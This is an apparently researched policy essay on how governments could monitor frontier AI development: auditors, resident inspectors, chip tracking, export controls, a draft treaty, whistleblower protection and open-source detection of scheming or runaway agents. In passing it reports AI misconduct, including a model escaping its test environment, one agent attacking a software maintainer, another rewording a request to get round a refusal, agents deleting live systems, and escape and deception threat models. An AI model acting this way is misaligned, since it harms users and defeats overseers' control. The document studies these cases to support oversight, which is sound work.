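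Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, and AI companies are starting out the same way. Financial auditing shows the danger. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after an accounting fraud that Andersen had let through.

One proposal is for governments to license private auditors, called independent verification organisations. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk of certain harms, and the auditors would work out how to check for them. Some versions would require every large developer to hire one, while others would protect developers that do so from certain lawsuits. The idea grew out of the "regulatory markets" that Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019.

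Licensed private bodies could pay salaries closer to the industry's and change their methods much faster than a federal agency can change a regulation. But the developer still picks the verifier, and there are very few developers. Every developer knows that a verifier with two of the five leading companies as clients can hardly afford to lose one. The government can revoke a lax verifier's licence, but recognising that its audits are lax takes much of the expertise officials hoped to get from outside.

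*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would assign an auditor to each audit, rather than letting the developer choose. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards and finance them from fees that developers opt into. Developers would still pay for the audits, but they couldn't choose a lenient auditor or threaten to replace a strict one.

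Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors partly because they expect federal agencies to become less expert and less independent. They cite two Supreme Court cases, one that ended judges' deference to agencies' reading of unclear laws and one about the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. The same worry applies to their plan, since politicians who could influence an agency might also influence the clearinghouse that chooses the auditors. The opt-in fees are a more immediate weakness because developers with the most to hide have the most reason not to opt in. A clearinghouse would also need enough qualified auditors to make assignment meaningful, so the memo includes funding for new ones.

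Khan questions whether a private industry of auditors is worth building. OpenAI proposed in June that large developers hire an independent auditor every year, but no certified assessors exist yet, and Khan expects the wider system OpenAI described to take several years to build. With roughly five frontier developers to cover, a government-run team could be faster and more independent. Khan also notes that the auditors OpenAI proposed would check whether a company had followed its own framework, not whether its public report was complete. Such an audit might not have uncovered the discrepancy METR found between Anthropic's internal and public reports.

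### Inspectors who stay

Governments already keep inspectors permanently inside some private companies, and draft legislation in Congress would do the same at AI developers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s. It has traditionally kept at least two at each of the country's more than 50 plant sites, and reassigned them within seven years to keep them from growing too close to the staff. Federal rules require the operator to give inspectors office space and the same immediate access as its regular employees, and forbid staff to announce that an inspector has arrived. The inspectors walk through the plant, watch the control room, read maintenance records and call in specialists when something looks wrong. Operators cover most of the cost through fees that the commission sets, so they can't reward inspectors for being lenient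 or dismiss them for being strict.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited bank supervisors as a precedent when he committed the company to embedded evaluators. Regulators place larger teams in banks. In 2012, about 110 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, roughly 70 from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and 40 from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. That year, traders in the bank's chief investment office, where regulators had placed no examiners, lost more than $6 billion. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, by contrast, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it but hadn't made the bank fix the problems quickly enough.

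These cases suggest that an AI inspector should sit with the teams that run unreleased models, not with the policy staff, and should be able to set deadlines for fixing problems. Teams of six at five developers would require 30 inspectors, and even JPMorgan's level of staffing would require 550. The number of inspectors is less of an obstacle than the skills they need. A government would struggle to find even 30 qualified people, and they would come from the same small pool that private auditors need.

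The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on standards. A reactor's licence sets precise limits on conditions such as pressure, temperature and how long a backup pump may be out of service, and an inspector can check readings against them. Nothing similar exists for AI. Even METR couldn't say for certain whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A resident inspector at an AI company would regularly have to make that kind of judgement about systems that change from month to month.

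A reactor also stays in one place, whereas copies of a model can run in many data centres at once. An inspector based at a company's headquarters without access to the logs would see little of what its models do. The most useful equivalent of walking through the plant is probably the right to search the records of what models did, without relying on the company to pick out the relevant ones. The company might miss some itself, as Anthropic did when its first search of its test transcripts for break-ins overlooked one.

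Federal employees can face criminal charges for leaking trade secrets, so a company has less reason to withhold its most sensitive material from government inspectors than from private auditors. But the public might not learn much from the inspectors' work. Bank examiners' findings are confidential by law, and the federal AI testing centre has reportedly stopped publishing its model reviews. METR, by contrast, published its doubts about Anthropic's monitoring. A government team might see far more than METR did but publish less, unless the law authorizing its inspections also required it to report publicly.

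## Tracking chips and data centres

Computing hardware is the input to AI development that outsiders can follow most easily. Data and research ideas can be stored on a disk, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, a building to house them and enough electricity for a town. Anyone who buys a satellite photograph can see an AI company's data centres, while an inspector inside the company depends on its records.

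### Few factories and large buildings

Most AI chips depend on a few companies. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the advanced processors at their core. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on those processors. Two or three firms dominate high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) consider this supply chain relatively easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret.

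China is building its own chip supply chain, but a shortage of memory is holding it back. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply that year, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's memory advantage to fall to 11 times by 2028. Governments could monitor memory factories for early signs of a jump in Chinese chip production.

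Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. Analysts usually measure that power in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip launched in 2022. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

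### From factory to workload

Tracking starts at the chip factory. If a government knows that 1,000 chips left the factory and can find only 950 in registered data centres, somebody has to account for the other 50. Nuclear inspectors keep similar records of uranium. The count has to include processors and memory as well as finished chips, because a company could otherwise assemble chips from unrecorded parts.

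In a chip-tracking system, sellers record each buyer, owners register where they install the chips, and inspectors check the register against the serial numbers on the racks. The system also has to cover customers and their parent companies, because you can't tell from a chip's location who benefits from it. For example, a data centre in Malaysia might belong to a company in Singapore that rents all its capacity to a developer in Beijing.

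Even a complete list of owners and tenants would not show how the chips are used. The leading developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Some of the rest probably goes to smaller developers, people running open-weight models, recommendation systems, video generators and biology models. The size of a data centre is therefore a good reason to ask what it is used for, but poor evidence that a frontier model is being trained there.

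The hardest step is telling whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. In training, thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results, which takes very fast connections. A finished model can answer a question on a few chips that exchange little data with the rest. An operator could therefore join its chips with slow cables to show that it isn't doing large-scale training. Scher and colleagues also suggest measuring power, heat and network traffic, and having operators declare their workloads so that inspectors can rerun some and compare the results.

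Training has become harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its training time answering practice problems. Chip owners may also find ways around any monitoring method. In that case, the fallback is to switch the chips off and have inspectors confirm that they stay off.

### Counting chips from cooling towers

Outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity without anyone's permission, as Epoch AI did in November 2026 for Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) started with the cooling equipment on the roofs. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units indicate how much power the computers inside can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.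 Another part of the campus had almost identical buildings but far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that it probably didn't hold powerful AI chips.

Analysts also had to work out which buildings were running. One image showed water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, coloured ghost images around the fans showed that the blades were turning. By August 2026, three of the four buildings were operating. Epoch AI's directory entry *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates their computing equipment at 170 megawatts, after allowing for a report that companies had filled about 76 percent of the racks in the area.

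Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's estimated chip sales, with a four-month lag for installation, to judge which chips were inside. They estimated that there were about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to roughly 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of an older model. The total is equivalent to 81,000 H100s, about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

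The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, which would give Horinger about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. The estimate is precise enough to judge whether China's largest sites rival America's, but not to detect 5,000 missing chips. The photographs also made the project visible early, since crews began clearing the land in October 2023, some 20 months before the first building started operating.

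National totals are much less reliable. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ 15-fold. Their own count, from more than 1,000 facilities, is over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells this kind of data and so has a commercial interest in finding other estimates poor, but that interest would not easily explain a 15-fold spread. These totals also include data centres that do no AI work.

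### What American export controls track

The United States already tracks some chips as a side effect of trying to keep them from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, has intermittently expanded its controls on advanced chips since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration never enforced it. A year later, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier for Nvidia to get licences to sell some fairly advanced chips to China.

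Until November 2026, these controls covered the chips but not remote use of them. The bureau decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet did not count as an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in another country. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade-press article, relays a *South China Morning Post* report that put this remote access at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity. The forecast came out three weeks before the new rule.

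That rule took effect on November 19. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies headquartered in America are exempt in those five countries if the exporter files reports.

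Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold is about 758 H100s, at one data centre or across several that operate as one. If those chips ran at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, they would perform 10^24 operations in about 15 days and 10^26 in just over four years. The rule allows modest training runs but should make it hard to rent enough chips in one place for a frontier model.

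The part of the new rule most useful for monitoring may be the requirement that data centres and exporters investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without something like the identity checks that banks run on their customers, the US government can't know how China uses computing power. The rule only partly fills this gap, because the companies collect the information and the government sees it mainly when they apply for a licence, file a report or come under investigation. The rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems, so somebody has to establish what a customer's chips are doing, which is the hardest part of tracking.

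Data centres already serving Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The bureau will then have to check many sites far from Washington. As of 2025, it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, and four of the five countries with new licensing rules are in Southeast Asia. Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls, but only if the evasion is detected.

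Chips that report their own location could relieve some of that burden. A chip would exchange coded messages with servers in known places, and the delay would limit how far away it could be. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds comes from at most 1,500 kilometres away. This can show that a chip sold to Singapore isn't in Beijing, but not which building it is in. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad. Barnett wants a stricter version, in which new chips must keep proving their location to work. That would catch more diversion, but foreign buyers might hesitate to depend on chips that stop working if a check fails.

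Export controls do not cover chips that stay in the United States, and most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres. The federal duty to report very large computing clusters ended when President Trump revoked the Biden executive order that imposed it.

### A treaty built on counting chips

The most detailed proposal for a complete tracking system is an international agreement drafted by Scher, Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want to stop the development of the most advanced AI, and the agreement is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) until it can be done safely. They accept that this could take decades and that governments currently lack the will to sign.

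| What the agreement limits | Level | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^22 operations | Inspectors must approve and monitor it |
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
| Groups of connected or co-located chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a declared, monitored site |

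The ban starts at a tenth of the European Union's reporting threshold and a hundredth of California's. Developers had passed this limit well before the draft appeared. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody can predict before training what a model will be able to do, and because better algorithms keep making smaller training runs more powerful.

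An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. New decisions would need the consent of both. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the body's director-general could change the thresholds immediately, which is far quicker than ordinary American rulemaking. The change could last up to 30 days, after which the council would have to approve it.

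Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and bring it into a declared site. Large data centres could stay in place and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely. Each country would update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count until inspectors certified their destruction.

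To train a model with more than 10^22 operations, a developer would have to give the technical body supervised access to all its code and data and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to consent in writing. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying.

New chips would stay under observation from fabrication to installation, and production would halt at any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor. Member countries could buy chips from one another fairly freely, but sales to non-members would normally be refused. Sales of chip-making machines would need the council's agreement even between members, because a country could otherwise build a chip industry under the treaty and then leave. Taiwan is a complication, since it makes most of the chips and China doesn't recognise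 its government. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suggest a similar arrangement.

The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training, training across scattered sites and better AI chips. Otherwise, new methods would let people do more each year with hardware too small to monitor. Verification would include interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress, so they think it is feasible to track many of them. Members that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and eventually action to disrupt their projects.

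### How governments could lose the option

Barnett identifies 15 pathways that could make such a regime impossible by the time governments wanted it. He sorts them into four groups and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Owners get around chip monitoring | Existing chips spread too widely to find; chip production spreads to more places | |
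| Training thresholds | | Training works across scattered small clusters; research restrictions fail | Algorithms keep getting more efficient; a new way of building AI needs far less training compute |
| Catastrophically dangerous models | | | A developer trains one; someone releases one; one escapes control and runs on its own |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; threats of enforcement aren't credible | Society comes to depend on AI; world power shifts or the great powers fight | |

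Three of the four reversible pathways are political. Leaders can change their minds about inspections, but an efficient algorithm can't be made secret again once it is widely known. A government also can't prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a dangerous model. The most capable open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. A model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may run on a few, so a government that failed to stop the training would have to monitor very small clusters.

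These ratings are Barnett's judgements, and he does not estimate how likely each pathway is or when it would close. He argues that governments should act early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. That reasoning would support acting at almost any date, so it is most persuasive for measures that impose little burden. Several of his proposals impose fairly little, such as recording where chips are and encouraging small customers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying their own. Limiting direct sales to those customers, which he also recommends, would be harder on them.

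Both proposals would let people keep running existing models without close supervision, on the assumption that those models aren't dangerous enough to need it. That assumption already looks doubtful. Scher and colleagues wrote that it wasn't obvious that running the models of August 2025 could advance superintelligence much. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI assistance now speeds up research there considerably. Today's models may still fall short of what Barnett calls catastrophically dangerous, but a regime that started now would probably have to check whether permitted models were doing prohibited research, and neither proposal has a proven way to do that.

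### Hidden chips and scattered training

Smuggling is a serious problem for the treaty because its ban starts so low. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 operations. About 400 would take a month. Those 400 chips would cost around $12 million at 2025 prices and, at Horinger's rate of power use, would draw less than a megawatt, far too little to stand out in a satellite image. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informants and tips from technicians. Smuggled chips are especially hard to find this way because, as Barnett notes, they may leave no financial trail.

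Training a frontier model with 10^26 operations in a month would take about 39,000 H100s, well above the smallest cluster that Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find. Hardware tracking is therefore quite good at revealing who could be training a frontier model, but considerably worse at enforcing a ban on training runs one-hundredth that size.

Training across scattered sites would narrow this advantage. If 100 clusters of 16 chips could work together without losing speed, they would reach the treaty's threshold for banned training in about a week, even though each cluster would be legal on its own. Slow connections between sites make such training less efficient, but frontier developers and smaller groups keep publishing ways to improve it, and Barnett expects this progress to be difficult to reverse. He suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering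 the permitted cluster size or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each would catch more prohibited training but also put more innocent computer users under surveillance.

### Military sites

Armed forces and intelligence agencies will not want foreign inspectors in their data centres, some of which hold a country's most sensitive secrets. The draft agreement therefore allows less physical access at these sites and relies more on automated checks. But 10,000 H100 chips in one exempt building could exceed the treaty's limit on training compute in little more than a day, so one badly monitored site could undermine the work of hundreds of inspectors elsewhere.

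Barnett cites the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. This is an encouraging precedent for giving inspectors access to military sites. However, inspectors could count missiles without learning much else. Chips are harder to inspect because those that process intelligence reports could also train a model, and checking which they are doing may expose the reports. Satellite images, power lines and purchase records can reveal that a military site has thousands of chips, but they are much less help in showing what the chips do.

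### Cost and privacy

The full regime would have drawbacks that a chip register would not. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, that it would hurt industry and financial markets, and that the United States would lose its lead. Inspectors would see training data that might include medical records or trade secrets, though they would be supervised and their access logged. Researchers who had broken no law would have to answer questions about their work.

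A government could also use a central register of chips and researchers to control its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that unrestricted development is more dangerous, because whoever first controlled a superintelligence could gain unrivalled power with little public oversight. This is a reasonable answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is much less persuasive to someone who doubts that, since they would be asked to accept definite new surveillance in return for protection against a speculative danger.

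### If governments don't want a halt

Few governments want to stop AI development, and the White House wants American companies to move faster. Barnett argues that governments would still need largely the same tools to slow or steer development as to halt it. A government that wanted every large model to receive certain safety training, for instance, would first have to know who was training large models. If it feared that rivals would ignore the rule, it would also need a way to check on them.

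Barnett limits this claim to governments that want a high degree of certainty. He accepts that comprehensive monitoring of training may be of little direct use to a government that relies on lawsuits, or on companies' reports about their own safety frameworks, as California largely does. Such a government does not need foreign inspectors or limits on research. It could still use a register of the largest clusters, with their owners and main tenants, to identify any company that had failed to file required reports. Clusters that large are easy to find, and the register would not require a treaty or a decision about whether AI development should ever stop.

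## Whistleblowers, open sources and intelligence agencies

A government can use a register of chips to decide which company to question, but it still relies on the company's answers. Some information reaches governments without passing through the company's management. Employees come forward, users post examples of odd model behaviour online, cloud providers keep records of what their customers run, and intelligence agencies collect secrets abroad.

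### When an employee sees a danger

Employees know things that reports and tests tend to miss, such as what an unreleased model did last week or which alerts nobody read, but they can lose a lot by speaking up. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law offered him little help. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". The risks that worried them weren't illegal, and they pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. They also objected to broad confidentiality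 agreements.

The United States has no single whistleblower law. Congress has usually passed protections after a scandal, as it did after Enron and the 2008 financial crisis, and tied them to the kind of wrongdoing involved. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law, but private employees generally have to point to a violation. This works reasonably well in industries with detailed safety rules, such as nuclear power, where an engineer can report a dangerous practice as a breach of the plant's licence. AI developers have few such rules, so an employee who thinks a model is dangerous may have no violation to report.

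Legislators sensibly prefer to protect reports of violations, because a court can check whether a company broke a rule, whereas two competent researchers may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. But Sayidali and colleagues note that the federal government has applied the "substantial and specific" danger test to its own staff for decades, and that courts haven't required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up.

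California's SB 53 protects reports of danger only if the danger is catastrophic, though it also protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53. After an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and reached Hugging Face, California concluded that the hack was too minor for its incident-reporting rules. An OpenAI employee who had foreseen the hack and warned an official might therefore have struggled to show a catastrophic risk. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments also narrowed whom the law protects. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a problem while doing other work may not qualify.

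New York is the main exception among the states, because its general whistleblower law covers dangers as well as violations. Even though legislators dropped the whistleblower provisions from the RAISE Act, workers there may have better protection than workers in California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters. In September, New York's attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

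### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would close much of this gap. It would protect anyone who reports a reasonable belief that a company has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover reports of security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system. Contractors and former employees would have the same protection, and companies couldn't use a contract to remove it or to force a dispute into arbitration.

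An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could ask a federal court for a jury trial if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. An employee who won would get reinstatement, double back pay, and compensation that includes legal costs. The bill's burden of proof comes from an aviation safety law. The employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

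That could matter in a case like one from January 2026, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't establish why she was fired, and Sayidali and colleagues worry about the message this sends to her former coworkers. Under the bill, if her concerns qualified and she showed that they had played a part in the firing, OpenAI would have to prove its account to the higher standard.

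The bill lists whom an employee may tell: managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress. It doesn't mention journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, and it would probably not protect someone who published an open letter like the one from 2024.

Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed in June 2026 that the bill hadn't moved since the Senate sent it to committee on the day it was introduced. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, where it is waiting. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. The Act had still not become law in mid-October, when the National Whistleblower Center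 was campaigning for it.

Better protection for whistleblowers would make serious problems more likely to come to light, but it wouldn't let a government track trends. Few people see the relevant evidence, and some of them will misjudge it. An agency that receives no reports also can't tell whether a company is running well or its staff are afraid to speak up.

### Counting misbehaviour on social media

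Users supply evidence more steadily. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which collects AI conversations that people have shared online. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the project looks for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developer didn't intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction.

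The Observatory first gathers posts on X that mention AI together with a word suggesting scheming or shock, and that include an image or a link to a shared chat. This produced about 3.4 million posts between October 12, 2025, and March 12, 2026. A cheap language model, told to keep borderline posts, discarded about 95 percent of them. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the remaining 183,420, including any text in screenshots, and scored each out of 9 for evidence of scheming. Of these, 895 scored 5 or more, the level at which scheming seems more likely than an ordinary mistake. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

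Most of the incidents only just qualified, with 516 scoring 5. The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. In a lower-scoring case, Gemini refused to transcribe a video for Claude Code, which got the transcript by rewording the request as help for people with hearing impairments. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents, and most of the harm was small or reversible, although one agent deleted systems that held two and a half years of students' work.

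The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion of scheming doesn't explain the whole rise. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that people may have been using more agents, or posting better evidence. If the use of agents also grew 4.9-fold, an individual agent was no more likely to misbehave in March than in October, but outsiders don't have the usage figures to check this.

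To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Claude agreed with their joint verdict slightly better than they agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that Claude scores posts much as an expert would, but both could mistake a fake post for a real one. Screenshots are easy to alter, though nobody can alter a shared chat link. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report side effects of medicines. Officials can't confirm every report, but a sudden cluster is worth investigating.

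The Observatory also depends on what users notice, so it will miss deceptions that succeed, and it cannot cover models that developers use only internally. But outsiders can make its count in the same way every month without asking companies for anything, which is rare in this field.

### Searching for a runaway agent

In *Signals in the Noise* (June 2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues ask whether public information could reveal an AI system operating outside human control. In a twelve-week project, they interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI safety, cybersecurity and open-source investigation, and adapted methods that analysts use to track hackers.

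Bollinger and colleagues consider two threat models. In the first, an agent escapes its developer, copies itself to outside servers and acquires money and computing power, which current models can't yet fully do. In the second, an institution gives an AI system broad authority, for example over a defence ministry's supplies, and the system gradually starts making decisions that nobody intended. Its explanations satisfy the people supervising it, and after a few months they can't easily work without it. The second threat requires no new abilities, so Bollinger and colleagues want near-term work to concentrate on it. They cite a December 2025 incident in which an Amazon Web Services coding agent, assigned a routine bug fix, deleted and rebuilt a live system and caused a 13-hour outage.

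They identify 12 traces that such systems might leave, and rate how feasible each is to detect and how much it would reveal.

| Feasibility | High value | Medium value | Low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Transcripts that users share; work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | Procurement and budget records; public code repositories; AI incident databases | |
| Medium | Traffic to the companies that run frontier models; explanations that hide what a system is doing | Suppliers' security practices; typical choices of web domain and cloud provider; unusual chains of decisions | Activity at an inhuman pace |
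| Low from open sources, high with a regulator's access | Unexpected connections or copies on other servers | | |

From these they draw three priority methods. The first is to collect transcripts, as the Observatory does. The second is to search internet address records, security certificates and hosting data for AI systems that connect to unexpected servers or copy themselves. This includes watching traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models, since an agent that relies on one has to contact it for every step of its reasoning. The third is to compare what a system reports to its operators with what it does.

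Bollinger and colleagues say that all three methods can work without help from developers or intelligence services. That is true of the first, transcript collection, which is the only one clearly ready for outsiders to use. Its top ranking is not an independent endorsement, however, because Tommy Shaffer Shane, who helped create the method, was the project's expert adviser. The claim is doubtful for the second method, finding copies on other servers, which they rate as easy only with data that a regulator would have to demand. Outsiders also can't watch a cloud provider's traffic, and an agent running an open-weight model on its own hardware wouldn't generate any. The third method requires records of what the system did, which usually belong to the institution that deployed it.

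Nobody has validated this framework against a confirmed case of loss of control, because Bollinger and colleagues knew of none. The ratings are judgements based on interviews and earlier research, and the finding that a system's output is the most reliable way to detect it comes from only three interviewees. Researchers could partially test the framework by checking whether public internet records from the dates of the known break-ins at Hugging Face and other organisations contained any warning.

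### What intelligence agencies can add

Chinese developers don't file reports in California or give unreleased models to American testers. Outsiders can examine the models those companies release and photograph their data centres, but they can't learn what the companies are holding back or how the Chinese military uses it. An intelligence agency might find out by intercepting messages, recruiting an employee or following payments for smuggled chips. This information is probably the most valuable thing such agencies could contribute, since every other channel works worst on foreign programmes.

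Governments have said very little about how much their intelligence agencies monitor foreign AI development, how many analysts work on it or what they have found. The National Security Agency opened an AI Security Center in 2023 to help protect American AI from foreign threats. The White House's action plan of July 2025 recommended that intelligence agencies collect information on foreign frontier AI projects and share it with what is now CAISSI, among others. The June 2026 order made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which American models count as "covered".

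Intelligence agencies also use a method that others could borrow, called indications and warning. Analysts decide in advance what they would expect to see before an attack, such as troops moving towards a border, and then watch for it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026, applies this to AI with seven indicators, including deception, scheming and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. Its companion piece, *Something Mysterious Is Happening*, reports that some have already appeared in experiments or real use. It is hard to decide how much of this should trigger an alarm because AI analysts have no past loss of control to study, whereas military analysts can study how past invasions began.

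American intelligence agencies face legal limits on spying on Americans, and most frontier AI developers are American. The agencies' findings are also hard for outsiders to check. In the late 1950s, American forecasters greatly overestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build, and the supposed Soviet lead helped justify a large American build-up. An exaggerated estimate of a Chinese AI project could similarly persuade American developers to rush their safety testing.

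### Data on use after release

Once a model is on sale, the companies that run it collect detailed records of its use. Duolingo, for instance, built a language tutor on GPT-4, so both Duolingo and OpenAI process what learners type. Microsoft runs models for the French developer Mistral. Open-weight models are harder to monitor because anyone with suitable hardware can run one, and the records may be scattered across thousands of small operators.

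*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments ask for some of this information, including the total volume of use, its breakdown by industry and region, what people use applications for, and how often AI systems can operate tools such as a web browser. It also proposes that governments link these figures to reports of harm, much as drug regulators study side effects alongside data on who takes a medicine. Usage figures for agents would show whether the Observatory's 4.9-fold rise reflected worse behaviour or just more agents.

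Britain already collects other economic data this way. Its statistics office receives aggregated figures from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it require businesses to complete surveys. Stein and colleagues think voluntary requests are quicker and more flexible, but warn that the companies on the best terms with government may supply most of the data. Companies also worry that figures broken down by industry would show competitors where demand is growing.

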